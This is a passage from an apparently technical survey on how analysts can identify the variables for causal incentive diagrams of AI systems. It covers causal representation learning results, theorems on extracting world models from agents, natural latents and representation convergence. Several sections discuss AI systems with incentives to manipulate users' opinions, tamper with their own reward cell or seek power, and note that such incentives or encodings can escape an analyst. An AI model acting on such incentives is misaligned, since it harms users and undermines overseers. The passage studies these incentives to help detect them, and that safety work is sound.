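Later tests on more complicated images have produced lower scores. In *CausalVerse*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025) simulated 24 detailed scenes with known causes, including falling objects, robots and traffic. They tried four methods on still images of three of the scenes: a ball on a slope, a cylinder pressing on a spring, and light bending as it passes through a material. A network trained on the correct answers had an average MCC of 0.99, while the best of the four methods had 0.58. That is lower than the 0.71 that $P$ and $Q$, the sum and difference that created a false incentive earlier, would score if $A$ and $B$ were independent and varied equally.

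The methods scored higher on a second measure, which uses all the learned numbers together to predict the true variables. The same method had an average $R^2$ of 0.91, and a method with an MCC of only 0.43 reached 0.97. So the methods had kept most of the information but spread each variable over several numbers. This is expected from the theory of blocks, and two of the four methods aim only to recover blocks.

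The comparison is harsh in one respect, because the data did not meet the methods' assumptions. The best method needs at least $2n+1$ different environments if $n$ hidden variables change between them, but it had only four. When Chen, Deng and colleagues simulated the spring again with enough environments, the method's score clearly improved. The method also needs to know which environment each picture came from. With the wrong labels on pictures of people in four indoor scenes, its $R^2$ fell to −6.8, far worse than always guessing the average. This is a concern for using a website's logs, where the environment labels might depend on incomplete records of a redesign. On video, none of five methods had an MCC above about 0.25.

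Results are better when a person supplies the variables. *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models* (Ding, Lai and colleagues, 2026) adds a causal graph to programs that predict what will happen next in a scene, then tests them on hypothetical changes. For example, in a simulation of three bodies moving under gravity, the test alters one body's position or velocity, and the program has to pick the resulting picture from a set of candidates. One program ranked the right picture first 11% of the time without the causal graph and 41% with it. During training, however, the method ties its learned variables to the simulator's true ones, which a person has already labelled. The paper's theorem about recovering the graph depends on that tie.

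*CIDER-FM* (2026) uses the light tunnel in a similar way, to estimate how strongly the red LEDs affect one of the light sensors when the filter angles are hidden. The analyst specifies the cause, the effect and the colours to adjust for, and the program does not estimate the angles.

### Extracting a model from a capable agent

An analyst could also take the diagram's variables from an agent that already copes well with the world. If such an agent must contain a causal model, perhaps the analyst could read the variables off that model.

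In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that, for almost all causal influence diagrams, the optimal policies under all mixtures of local interventions determine the graph and the probabilities for every variable that affects utility. A local intervention replaces a variable's value $v$ with $f(v)$ for some function $f$, for example by fixing the value or adding 3 to it. In a mixture, one of several interventions happens with known probabilities. The theorem's two main assumptions are that the decision does not affect utility through other variables and that the best policy depends on how the environment behaves.

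An example adapted from *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) shows how choices reveal probabilities. An agent bets on whether an unseen lamp is lit or dark and gets a point for being right. An unreliable switch may affect the lamp. When the switch is off, the lamp is dark 70% of the time, but the observer does not know this.

1. The observer tells the agent that the switch is off. The agent bets on "dark".
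2. The observer now offers a mixture. With probability $q$ the switch is off, and otherwise someone forces the lamp to be lit. The chance of darkness is $0.7q$.
3. The observer lowers $q$ until the agent changes its bet. This happens when $0.7q = \tfrac12$, so at $q = \tfrac57$.
4. From the change at $\tfrac57$, the observer works out that the chance of darkness with the switch off is $1/(2q) = 0.7$.
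5. The observer repeats this with the switch on, this time mixing in a forced dark lamp. If the agent changes its bet at $q = \tfrac59$, the chance of darkness is 0.1.

The two chances differ, and the observer set the switch each time, so the switch affects the lamp. The observer can infer this causal arrow from the agent's bets alone.

The observer can recover an approximate causal model from an imperfect agent whose expected utility is always within $\delta$ of the best possible. The model's errors grow in proportion to $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small, though weak arrows may be missing from it. Conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to find approximately optimal policies. Richens and Everitt also tested the extraction on 1,000 random simulated environments with two hidden variables to see how its errors grow as the agent gets worse.

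None of this supplies the variables. The observer in the example had to know that there was a switch and a lamp before asking about them. The theorem also fixes the set of environment variables at the start, and the agent must adapt to interventions on all of them. Richens and Everitt mention a change in the set of variables as an example of a shift that interventions do not naturally represent.

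The first assumption also excludes the cases that matter most here, because no chance variable can have a control incentive if the decision cannot affect utility through other variables. The theorem covers a system that predicts which posts a user will like, but not one whose posts affect clicks by changing the user's opinions.

Ceriscioli and Mohan removed this assumption. Their algorithm takes the optimal policies of an agent whose decisions do affect its environment and works back from utility, finding the causes of each variable in turn. It needs the following in advance:

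- a list of all the variables
- the full utility function
- the variables next to the decision in the graph, including those it directly affects

It then finds the remaining arrows and the probabilities for every variable that the decision does not directly affect. So if posts directly affect opinions, someone has to supply that arrow. A published version, *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (2025), extends the results to sequences of decisions in which the agent sees only part of the state. *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents* (Ceriscioli, 2026) suggests a use close to incentive analysis, which is to find out which parts of its environment an agent considers safe to manipulate. This might help to limit power-seeking. It is only a research plan so far, but it has the advantage of examining the agent's beliefs rather than an analyst's diagram.

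### Agents with many goals

Ordinary AI agents are more often asked to pursue new goals than to cope with arbitrary interventions. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) therefore considers an agent that can pursue many goals in one environment. The environment has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and each action leads from one state to another with fixed probabilities. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between two such sequences.

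Suppose that for every goal with at most $n$ sub-goals in sequence, the agent succeeds at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent. Let $P$ be the true probability that an action leads from one given state to another. The agent's policy then determines an estimate $\hat P$ with

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For example, suppose an agent succeeds half as often as the best one on goals with up to 101 sub-goals. If the true probability is ½, the estimate is off by at most 0.1. The extraction method offers the agent either-or goals and observes which option it pursues, since its choice shows which one is more likely to succeed. Richens and colleagues prove that nothing comparable is possible for agents that care only about the next state, because such an agent can be optimal while its policy contains no information about the probabilities.

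They also tested the extraction on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. Even so, as agents learned to handle longer goals, the extracted model's average error fell at about the rate the theorem would suggest.

This theorem also takes the states as given. It applies only when the agent can see the whole state, and Richens and colleagues leave open what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables. The transition probabilities also do not settle every causal question. If a state consists of a user's mood and opinions at the same moment, the probabilities are almost always compatible both with mood affecting opinions and with opinions affecting mood. In the earlier example, where posts affect both, the system's incentive to control mood depends on which of these is true.

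### Good performance with a poor model

These theorems concern information contained in a policy. An engineer looking for variables would more naturally examine the numbers in the part of the system that is supposed to model the world. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) tested whether those numbers track the state of the world at all.

The study covered three systems. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 learn a model of the environment while training for a particular task, whereas LeWM first learns to predict without any reward, then uses its predictions to plan. The simulated physics tasks were simple: swinging a pendulum upright (Pendulum), doing the same with a pole on a moving cart (CartPole), and reaching a target with a two-jointed arm (Reacher).

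Write $r(s)$ for the system's internal encoding of a state $s$, $f$ for what an action $a$ really does to the state, and $\hat f$ for what the system predicts it will do to the encoding. A faithful model satisfies

$$\hat f(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a)),$$

and gives different states different encodings. The equation has the same form as Cohen's condition for an accurate summary.

Latent rollout consistency measures how closely a system satisfies the equation over several steps. The researchers encode the start of an episode and have the system predict forward, using the actions taken but no new observations. After $H$ steps, they compare the predicted encoding with the system's encoding of what actually happened. The score is the $R^2$ between the two across many episodes, so a faithful model scores 100% for every $H$.

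Four of the results for CartPole show how far this can come apart from success at the task:

| System | Input | Consistency after 30 steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | True state | 83.4% | 878 |
| TD-MPC2 | One image, plus velocities | 5.0% | 865 |
| LeWM | True state | 99.9% | 757 |
| LeWM | One image, plus velocities | 94.4% | 195 |

When given images, TD-MPC2 earned nearly its full reward even though its predictions 30 steps ahead were almost unrelated to what happened. LeWM predicted well over the same 30 steps but could not do the task, perhaps because swinging the pole up takes longer than that. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that training for a single task allows shortcuts, or that TD-MPC2's policy and its estimates of future reward contain information that its explicit model lacks.

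This means that an analyst cannot infer from good performance that a system's internal variables are worth putting in a diagram. It does not contradict the theorems, because TD-MPC2 learned one task, while the theorems require success across many goals or many changes to the environment. The theorems also guarantee only that an observer could work out a model from the agent's choices. That model might be stored anywhere in the system, or in no particular place.

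Part of the difficulty was that a single image does not show velocity. Another part was the mixing function. The researchers gave LeWM the true state scrambled by up to three layers, each of which could in principle be undone exactly. LeWM did the task with one layer but failed with two or three, although no information had been lost. The researchers tested only three systems on three toy problems, and they present the results as counterexamples rather than as a conclusion about all world models.

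Even a perfect score would not determine the variables. If an encoding $r$ is faithful, so is $T(r)$ for any invertible $T$, with the predictions translated to match. So an encoding that used $P$ and $Q$ would track the world exactly as well as one that used $A$ and $B$, but only one of them leads to the right conclusions about incentives.

### Letting a language model choose the names

Language models can work in the opposite direction, starting with a name and then looking for something to measure. *Discovery of the Hidden World with Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called COAT that does this. In one example, a language model reads some reviews of apples, each with a rating, and proposes factors that might explain the ratings, such as size or smell. It then scores every review on each factor, and a standard causal search algorithm looks for links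 among the scores. Reviews that the factors explain badly go back to the language model, which proposes further factors.

This method meets the labelling requirement with almost no extra work, and a person can read the list and object to it. But it may not find every variable that incentive analysis needs, because it looks for factors that together account for the rating. Suppose posts affect a user's mood, mood affects opinions, and opinions affect clicks. Once the list includes opinions, mood adds nothing to the prediction of clicks, so a search aimed at predicting clicks could stop without finding mood. The recommender would still have a control incentive on mood, but the analysis would miss it. A language model's proposals also come from human writing, so they are more likely to cover familiar worries than new ones. Its score for "opinions" can be doubted for the same reasons as any other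 measurement of them.

*Language Agents Meet Causality* (2024), by Gkountouras, Lindemann and colleagues, combines the two approaches. Its method learns variables from images and actions, as BISCUIT does, then links them to words so that a language model can describe a situation, propose an action and get a prediction of what would happen. The language model planned better with this simulator than without it, especially over many steps. But linking the variables to words requires some images labelled with the true variables. A person therefore still has to decide which variables to include, though labelling some images is much less work than labelling all of them.

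### Incentives over learned variables

None of these experiments computes an incentive verdict from the variables it recovers. Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, draw a causal influence diagram but do not compute a verdict from it. In their example, a robot that pushes red and blue blocks around a table would learn variables for each object and for relations between objects, such as one block leaning on another. The diagram includes these variables, with the robot's action as the decision and its goal as the utility.

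They also count a re-description of the learned variables as harmless only if it carries over to everything else in the model at once: the effects of actions, the parts of the world each action touches, and the utility. If it does, the best policy in one description corresponds to the best policy in the other. That is enough for someone who wants the robot to act well, but not for incentive verdicts, since the agent with $P$ and $Q$ had the same choices and utility as the one with $A$ and $B$. The diagram also puts all the learned variables at a given moment into a single node, so a path test could give only one verdict for blocks, gripper and goal together.

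Kori and Russo leave algorithms and experiments to future work. The light tunnel would be a reasonable first experiment because its operators know the true diagram. Software controls how the colours depend on one another, so the operators could make green depend on red, give an agent control of red and reward it for the brightness at a sensor. The agent would then have a control incentive on green, and the operators could check whether the learned variables showed it.

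## Natural latents: variables that different observers would share

Methods for recovering causal variables assume that the data came from a true set of variables. They don't explain why a person would have concepts for those variables, or why two learners with different experience should settle on the same ones. The natural abstraction hypothesis would explain both, because it holds that the structure of the world leads people and machines to the same high-level concepts. If it is right, an analyst could draw a causal influence diagram in familiar terms and expect an AI system's model of the world to contain roughly the same variables.

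### The claims in the hypothesis

The hypothesis, which John Wentworth has developed since about 2020, combines several claims, and some could be true while others are false:

1. Good summaries exist. An engineer can predict what a computer will do from the voltages on its chips, without following every electron.
2. Most minds draw on the same small pool of information. Some track the speed of a rotating gear and others its temperature, but none track the thermal motion of one particular atom in it.
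3. The concepts that minds form from this pool are roughly discrete. They track the gear's speed $\omega$ and its temperature $T$, but not arbitrary blends such as $\omega^\alpha T^\beta$.
4. A general-purpose mind can learn a concept it lacks once the concept becomes relevant. Someone who has never seen snow needs only a few examples.
5. People and machine-learning systems both belong to the class of minds for which this holds.
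6. Natural concepts depend only on information that many separate parts of a system carry. Most information is not like this, because noise and chaos wipe out details over distance.

Discreteness matters for incentive analysis because if minds were free to use any blend of variables, two of them could hold the same information about the world and still disagree about an agent's incentives. The logarithm of $\omega^\alpha T^\beta$ is a weighted sum of $\log \omega$ and $\log T$, much like $P = A + B$ in the coin example. There, $P$ had a control incentive that neither $A$ nor $B$ had.

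Whether real minds and models converge is an empirical matter. The mathematics concerns when they would have to.

### Mediation and redundancy

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, imagine two observers, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about some observations but may explain them with different latent variables. They ask when Alice can be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whichever one Bob uses.

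Alice and Bob must first agree on how to divide the observations into parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$. A latent variable $\Lambda$ mediates between the parts if they are independent given its value:

$$P(x_1, x_2 \mid \lambda) = P(x_1 \mid \lambda)\,P(x_2 \mid \lambda).$$

A latent variable $\Lambda$ is redundant if each part is enough to determine it, so that $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$. The bias of a die mediates between rolls, because once you know the bias, knowing one roll doesn't help you predict the next. In a photograph of a bicycle, the bicycle's colour is redundant across small patches, because any patch shows it. A natural latent both mediates between the parts and is redundant across them.

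Temperature is the standard example. In a sealed container of gas at equilibrium, any chunk with enough molecules gives a precise estimate of the temperature, so temperature is approximately redundant. Collisions scramble everything else, so chunks far enough apart are approximately independent given the temperature.

Other descriptions of the gas meet only one of the conditions. The position and velocity of every molecule in one chunk would mediate, since they determine the temperature, but nobody could work them out from a different chunk. Whether the gas is above 20 degrees is redundant, except very near 20 degrees, but it doesn't mediate. Knowing that the gas is above 20 degrees still leaves the chunks correlated, because if one is at 35 degrees, the other is too.

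### Why natural latents translate

The central theorem is that if $\Lambda$ mediates between the two parts and $\Lambda'$ is redundant over them, then $\Lambda$ determines $\Lambda'$. Intuitively, the mediator must contain any information the parts share, and a redundant variable is information they share.

The exact case has a short proof. Redundancy means that $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ always agree, since both equal $\Lambda'$. Mediation means that $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent once we fix $\Lambda$, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent too. If $\Lambda'$ could still be either 0 or 1 with $\Lambda$ fixed, then $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ would sometimes disagree, because they are independent. They never do, so each value of $\Lambda$ determines the value of $\Lambda'$.

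A natural latent is the smallest mediator, because every other mediator determines it. It is also the largest redundant variable, because it determines every other redundant variable. Two natural latents over the same parts determine each other, so they differ only in how they encode the same information.

So if Alice's latent is natural and Bob's mediates, hers is a function of his. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that if Alice's latent mediates and is a function of every mediating latent Bob could choose, then it is natural. Bob could choose $X_1$ itself, which trivially mediates between $X_1$ and $X_2$, so Alice's latent must be a function of $X_1$. By the same argument it must be a function of $X_2$, which makes it redundant and therefore natural.

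The guarantee holds in only one direction. If Alice is a person and Bob is an AI system, the system's latent may contain far more than hers. Her concept is a function of the system's variables, but she still has to find that function.

### Two batches of coin flips

Real cases satisfy the conditions only approximately, and the theorem has a version for them. Measure uncertainty by entropy $H$, in bits, where a fair coin flip has one bit. Write $I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda)$ for the information that the parts still share once we know $\Lambda$, which is zero for an exact mediator. Then

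$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda) + H(\Lambda' \mid X_1) + H(\Lambda' \mid X_2).$$

The bound follows from two inequalities:

$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le I(\Lambda'; X_1 \mid \Lambda) + H(\Lambda' \mid X_1),$$
$$I(\Lambda'; X_1 \mid \Lambda) \le I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda) + H(\Lambda' \mid X_2).$$

The first splits the uncertainty about $\Lambda'$ into what $X_1$ would resolve and what would remain. The second holds because $X_2$ almost determines $\Lambda'$, so $X_1$ can share little more information with $\Lambda'$ than with $X_2$.

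In an example from Wentworth and Lorell, Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which amounts to whether heads or tails came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips.

The bias mediates exactly between the batches. The median of the first batch is nearly redundant, because the second batch usually has the same median. Carol would be unsure of the first batch's median only if the bias were close to ½. The bias can be estimated to within about 0.03 from 1,000 flips, so she would be unsure over a range of biases about 0.06 wide, where her uncertainty is up to about one bit. That suggests an average of roughly 0.06 bits, and the exact calculation gives 0.058.

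If we count this error once for each batch, the theorem implies that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. The median comes from the first batch, so that batch contributes no error and we can tighten the bound to 0.058 bits. The true figure is about 0.04 bits.

With only three flips, there is no good natural latent. A redundant variable would have to be readable from a single flip, so it could contain at most one bit. But one flip neither determines another nor makes the remaining flips independent. The method works because the flips are grouped into large batches. Wentworth and Lorell recommend such grouping in general because their error bounds get worse as the number of parts grows.

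### Natural latents in a recommender

A site could divide each user's click history into odd-numbered and even-numbered days. A stable political leaning would probably show up in dozens of clicks in each half, so either half would be enough to estimate it, even if no single click revealed it. If nothing else about the user persisted, the two halves would be independent given the leaning, and the leaning would be an approximate natural latent.

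Many other things do persist, including the user's age, language and favourite football team. The natural latent over the two halves contains all of them. Since the theorems fix a natural latent only up to re-encoding, a variable that mixes political leaning with age and one that keeps them separate fit equally well. In causal representation learning, this is called recovering a block of variables.

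Dividing the system into parts differently can separate the members of the block. Two gas-filled cylinders with an insulating piston between them settle at the same pressure but can stay at different temperatures. Pressure alone is therefore a natural latent across the cylinders, while pressure and temperature together are a natural latent within each one. Likewise, an analyst might look for what a user's news clicks and political survey answers have in common, which should be mostly political leaning.

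Whether natural latents help with the hidden incentive in the crude recommender also depends on the choice of parts. In that example, the user's opinion was $O = R + \varepsilon$, where $R$ was the content shown, and replacing $O$ with $O' = O - R$ hid the system's incentive to change opinions. If the parts are two large batches of clicks that depend only on the opinion, they are independent given $O$, and each reveals $O$ approximately, so $O$ is an approximate natural latent. $O'$ is not, because both batches still vary with $R$ when $O'$ is fixed. This is encouraging, because with these parts the method picks out the variable that shows the incentive.

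However, if each part also records the content shown, the natural latent becomes the pair $(R, O)$. That pair carries the same information as $(R, O')$, so the misleading description is possible again.

Requiring redundancy can also exclude variables that matter for safety. If a system's reward sits in a single memory cell and nothing else reveals its value, the reward is not redundant, because only one part of the world contains the cell, however the world is divided. The system could still have a control incentive on the cell. Keeping several copies of the reward log would make the reward redundant without changing its importance to the system. Designers can add the reward to the diagram by hand because they built it, but they may not know about every password or hardware setting that a capable system would find useful to change.

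### Prediction without intervention

Neither condition mentions interventions. Both concern a probability distribution, and different causal arrangements can produce the same one.

On one site, each user has a fixed leaning, left or right, and the recommender learns it and shows matching posts. On a second site, the recommender picks a leaning at random for each new user and shows matching posts, and the user adopts that leaning. On both sites, the posts a user sees have the same slant as the comments the user writes. If the posts and comments have nothing else in common, their shared slant is an exact natural latent between them on both sites.

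Suppose that leanings affect clicks and that the recommender's utility is clicks. On the second site, a path runs from the recommender's decision through the user's leaning to clicks, so the diagram admits a control incentive on the leaning. The first site's diagram has no arrow from posts to leaning, so it admits no such incentive. Alice and Bob could therefore agree on every prediction about posts and comments, and share the natural latent, but disagree about whether the diagram admits a control incentive.

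Natural latents can therefore suggest nodes for a causal influence diagram, but drawing the arrows requires other evidence, which could come from experiments or from records of what users thought before they first saw a recommendation. A control incentive also requires a well-defined way to set the latent variable, which the conditions for a natural latent don't guarantee.

### The choice of parts

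The definition presupposes a division into parts, and a different division can give a different natural latent. Spirtes compared the positions of two particles with mixtures of those positions, and a similar pair shows the problem here. Let the particles have four equally likely arrangements on a line:

| Particle 1 | Particle 2 | Centre of mass | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | −2 |
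| −3 | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| −1 | −3 | −2 | −2 |

If the parts are the two positions, either one reveals the whole arrangement, so the natural latent contains both bits of information about the system. If the parts are the centre of mass and the separation, they are independent, and the natural latent is a constant, which contains no information. Both descriptions are complete, and physicists use both.

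Wentworth answers by appealing to physical locality. Influences in our universe pass between neighbouring places, which strongly favours dividing the world into regions of space and time. A variable that blends the states of five distant regions makes little sense, and no creature would perceive the world that way. Observers can still describe each region in their own way, because if we replace $X_1$ with any invertible function of $X_1$, the parts remain independent given $\Lambda$, and each part still determines $\Lambda$.

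This reply helps, but it does not obviously rule out the centre of mass. Describing a large body by its centre of mass and the displacements from it seems reasonable, even though the centre of mass combines the positions of every particle. A series of small changes that each mix only neighbouring regions can also add up to one that mixes everything, if the neighbourhoods overlap. Wentworth would need to specify which transformations count as local in a way that works for finite systems.

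Locality also helps less with a user's opinions and interests, which have no separate locations. The evidence about them comes in separate pieces, such as clicks on different days, so an analyst can usually find a sensible way to divide it. But there are several sensible ways, and as the crude recommender showed, whether each part includes the posts can change the result. Natural latents replace the problem of choosing variables with that of choosing parts, which is often easier, but general arguments against privileged variables apply to the parts as well.

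### When natural latents do not exist

An exact natural latent exists only if the parts are independent given the value of some quantity on which they always agree. Very little noise is enough to prevent this. *Two Classical Answers to "What do Two Variables Share?"* (2026) considers two copies of a fair coin flip, one of which has a small chance of being replaced by a fresh flip:

| Chance of replacement | Information both observers can extract with certainty | Mutual information |
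|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 bit | 1.000 bits |
| 1% | 0 bits | 0.955 bits |
| 10% | 0 bits | 0.714 bits |

The middle column is a measure that Gács and Körner introduced in 1973, the entropy of the largest variable that each observer can compute from their own data. It is zero when every combination of values is possible. In 1975 Wyner proposed a measure based on how complicated a variable must be to explain the whole dependence between the observations. Mutual information always lies between the two. For example, if a copy of a coin flip is wrong 10% of the time, Gács and Körner's measure is 0 bits, mutual information is 0.531 bits and Wyner's measure is 0.873 bits. An exact natural latent exists only when all three are equal.

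So everything depends on how good an approximation can be. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) finds the answer for two observers whose data are Gaussian with correlation $\rho$. Let $r$ be the correlation between their data that the latent leaves unexplained, and define the redundancy error as what one observer's data would still reveal about the latent to someone who had the other's. With equal errors for the two observers, the smallest possible error is

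$$\tfrac12 \log_2 \frac{1+\rho}{1+r} \text{ bits}.$$

If a latent explains all the dependence between the observers' data, $r$ is 0 and the redundancy error approaches half a bit as $\rho$ approaches 1. The error drops to zero only when the observers' data are identical, since each observer can then use the data as the latent. Leaving some dependence unexplained reduces the redundancy error. For nearly identical data, the best balance is $r = \tfrac12$, where the redundancy error and the unexplained information are both about 0.21 bits.

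*Introduction: Gaussian Natural Latents* (2026) says that the world is not even approximately Gaussian, but the half-bit also appears with a biased coin or die. A second, equally long batch of flips doubles the data, which halves the variance of the estimated bias. This provides half a bit of information regardless of the batch length.

For most purposes this floor seems tolerable. A batch of 1,000 flips provides about 4.4 bits about the bias, so the half-bit is a small fraction of what the observers share, and that fraction shrinks with longer batches. Carol's median is easier to share, with an error of only 0.058 bits, because it is a cruder summary. But it also explains less, since knowing that both batches had more heads than tails doesn't fully explain why their numbers of heads tend to be similar. Two observers may therefore agree almost perfectly on whether a user leans left or right,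 but less well on how far.

It also matters whether anyone can compute the latent from the data. Some versions of the theory allow a natural latent to include random noise, which nobody could compute from the data. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever an approximate latent of this kind exists, a deterministic one exists with comparable errors. A first proof, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, had an invalid step. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* describes counterexamples in which the error in a key transformation was unbounded, although numerical evidence still supported the conjecture. *Redux: (∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* proved it in August 2026. An analyst who finds evidence of a noisy natural latent can therefore also expect a computable one, though possibly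 with somewhat larger errors.

Some everyday concepts fail the redundancy condition. No single atom of a dog reveals that it belongs to a dog, and even a fairly large piece may not. Wentworth accepts that full redundancy is too strict for most everyday concepts. A weaker condition would require that most random samples of, say, 2% of the atoms reveal the dog. But a code can spread a message over many variables so that any 2% of them reveal it while smaller samples reveal nothing, and the theorem's guarantee then fails. Such codes need enormously complicated variables, so the weaker condition might work if the size of each variable were limited.

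### Observers who almost agree

Alice and Bob also have to make identical predictions about the parts. An analyst and a capable AI system would at best make similar predictions, and *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) shows that similar predictions can be far from enough.

The counterexample is a channel that carries a million random bits. If it works, the output equals the input, and the input is an exact natural latent between them. If it is broken, the output is unrelated to the input, and the natural latent is a constant. Alice assigns a probability of $2^{-50}$ to the channel being broken, and Bob assigns the same probability to it working.

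Alice's and Bob's predictions are only about 50 bits apart by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure. That is roughly the evidence needed to turn one opinion into the other. Yet Alice's natural latent contains a million bits about the data, while Bob's contains none. Each latent is natural in its own observer's model, with an error of about a billionth of a bit.

One response is that this is not a problem. A short paper reporting a decisive experiment can change how scientists divide up the brain, and it seems right that their concepts should change with it. Alice and Bob also disagree about something basic, whereas a person and a model trained on human writing might have more similar views of the world. That is plausible for dogs and chairs, but less so for whatever a system has discovered about influencing people, where the analyst may be in Bob's position.

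Observers can partly fix this by constructing a latent through resampling, which means drawing new values for each part of the data given the rest, instead of using the input itself as the latent. In the channel example, Alice's and Bob's resampled latents still differ in how much information they contain, but given a value of the latent, their predictions about the data differ by only about 100 bits. An addition to the post proves a general bound of this kind, though the bound gets worse as the number of variables grows.

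A related theorem concerns data pooled from several sources, such as users in different countries. According to *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* (2024), if a latent stays natural over the pooled data when the proportions of the sources change, it is approximately natural within each source. An analyst can check this condition in practice, because logs are easy to pool in different proportions.

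Another suggestion, from a comment on the channel example, is to change the measure of distance to account for interventions, so that two models would be close only if they implied similar ways of controlling the world. This would suit incentive analysis well, because it would distinguish the site that adapts to users' leanings from the one that creates them. Nobody in that discussion worked out the idea in detail.

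Even perfect agreement about sensor readings may not be enough, because, as a commenter on the forum version of *Natural Latents* notes, people often care about things that typical sensors do not come close to determining. For example, natural latents over clicks can include a user's wellbeing only as far as clicks reveal it.

### Translations that nobody can compute

The theorems guarantee that a translation between Alice's and Bob's latents exists, but not that anyone can carry it out. Entropy measures how much information data contain, regardless of how hard it is to extract. For example, a one-way permutation is easy to compute, and its output contains all the information in its input, so the two count as the same latent in the theory. But as far as anyone knows, recovering the input from the output is infeasible.

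This objection weakens the hypothesis's most attractive consequence for safety, the hope that an analyst could look inside an AI system and recognise a variable such as "the user's opinion". Under the theorems, the system could still store that information in a form that no analyst could decode. Wentworth accepts the objection and has made the encoding of abstractions one of his main lines of work. Ordinary training probably does not produce an encoding as hard to decode as a one-way permutation, but the present theorems do not address how systems learn.

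### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation approaches the same problem through the storage and retrieval of information. *Condensation* (2025) contrasts it with Claude Shannon's information theory, which covers how to encode information when one has to encode all of it, whereas condensation covers situations where one needs only some of the information at a time. *Condensation and Relevance* compares the latent variables to books in a library, with a card catalogue that lists which books to fetch for each question.

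A small example shows why this favours some latent variables over others. Say a user's leaning takes one bit to record, and the other details of the user's clicks in January and February take ten bits each. A librarian could arrange the 21 bits in three ways:

| Arrangement | Bits fetched for January alone | Bits fetched for both months |
|---|---|---|
| One book with everything | 21 | 21 |
| One book per month, each including the leaning | 11 | 22 |
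| One book for the leaning and one for each month's details | 11 | 21 |

Only the last arrangement, which puts the leaning in its own book, is never wasteful. In this noiseless case, the leaning is also the exact natural latent between the two months.

Condensation can assign separate latents to different groups of observations, which suits a world where some facts are relevant to many questions and others to only a few. *A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents* (2026) presents condensation as a response to the worry that how a model divides into concepts is arbitrary, because it depends on details such as the prior and the implementation.

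The theory's argument that two agents will have corresponding concepts assumes that they already agree on some "given variables", such as the readings of scientific instruments. In the example of the user's leaning, the given variables are the two months of clicks. Dividing the data into different parts can change a natural latent, just as a different set of books could be best if the librarian had to answer questions about different combinations of the data.

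## Evidence that minds and models converge on concepts

The natural latent theorems give conditions under which different observers must share a concept. Whether real networks and people do share concepts is an empirical question, and researchers have measured several different things that they call convergence. Two recommenders that learn separately from the same users might have similar geometry, so that users who are close together in one system's internal space are also close together in the other's. They might have the same individual variables, with one number for mood and another for opinion. Or they might predict the same responses to intervention, such as the same change in clicks if someone changed only a user's opinion. Most of the evidence concerns geometry, but incentive verdicts depend on individual variables and responses to intervention.

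### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things, which here correspond to pictures and text.

A network turns each input into a vector, a list of numbers also known as an embedding. Two networks' vectors are not directly comparable, so Huh and colleagues compared neighbours instead. They took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture $i$, they found the $k = 10$ other pictures closest to it in a vision model, $N_i$, and the ten captions closest to its caption in a language model, $N'_i$. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average overlap:

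$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_i \cap N'_i|}{k}.$$

Identical neighbours give a score of 1, and unrelated vectors give about 0.01.

Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks agreed more with one another. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with vision models, even though they had learned only from text. But the highest score between a vision model and a language model was about 0.16, meaning they shared fewer than two in ten nearest neighbours. Huh and colleagues left open whether this was strong agreement obscured by noise or poor agreement.

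They suggested three causes of convergence: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are better at finding the best one, and training favours simple solutions. They also gave a mathematical argument for an idealised world in which every picture and every caption corresponds to exactly one event. Some networks learn by distinguishing observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. The ideal result of this training is a set of vectors $f$ with

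$$f(a) \cdot f(b) = \log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + c,$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability of $a$ and $b$ occurring close together and $c$ is a constant. Pictures and captions of the same events have the same probabilities, so both networks end up with the same products. Huh and colleagues accept that real pictures and captions contain different information, which limits how far their networks can agree.

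### Correcting for chance and scale

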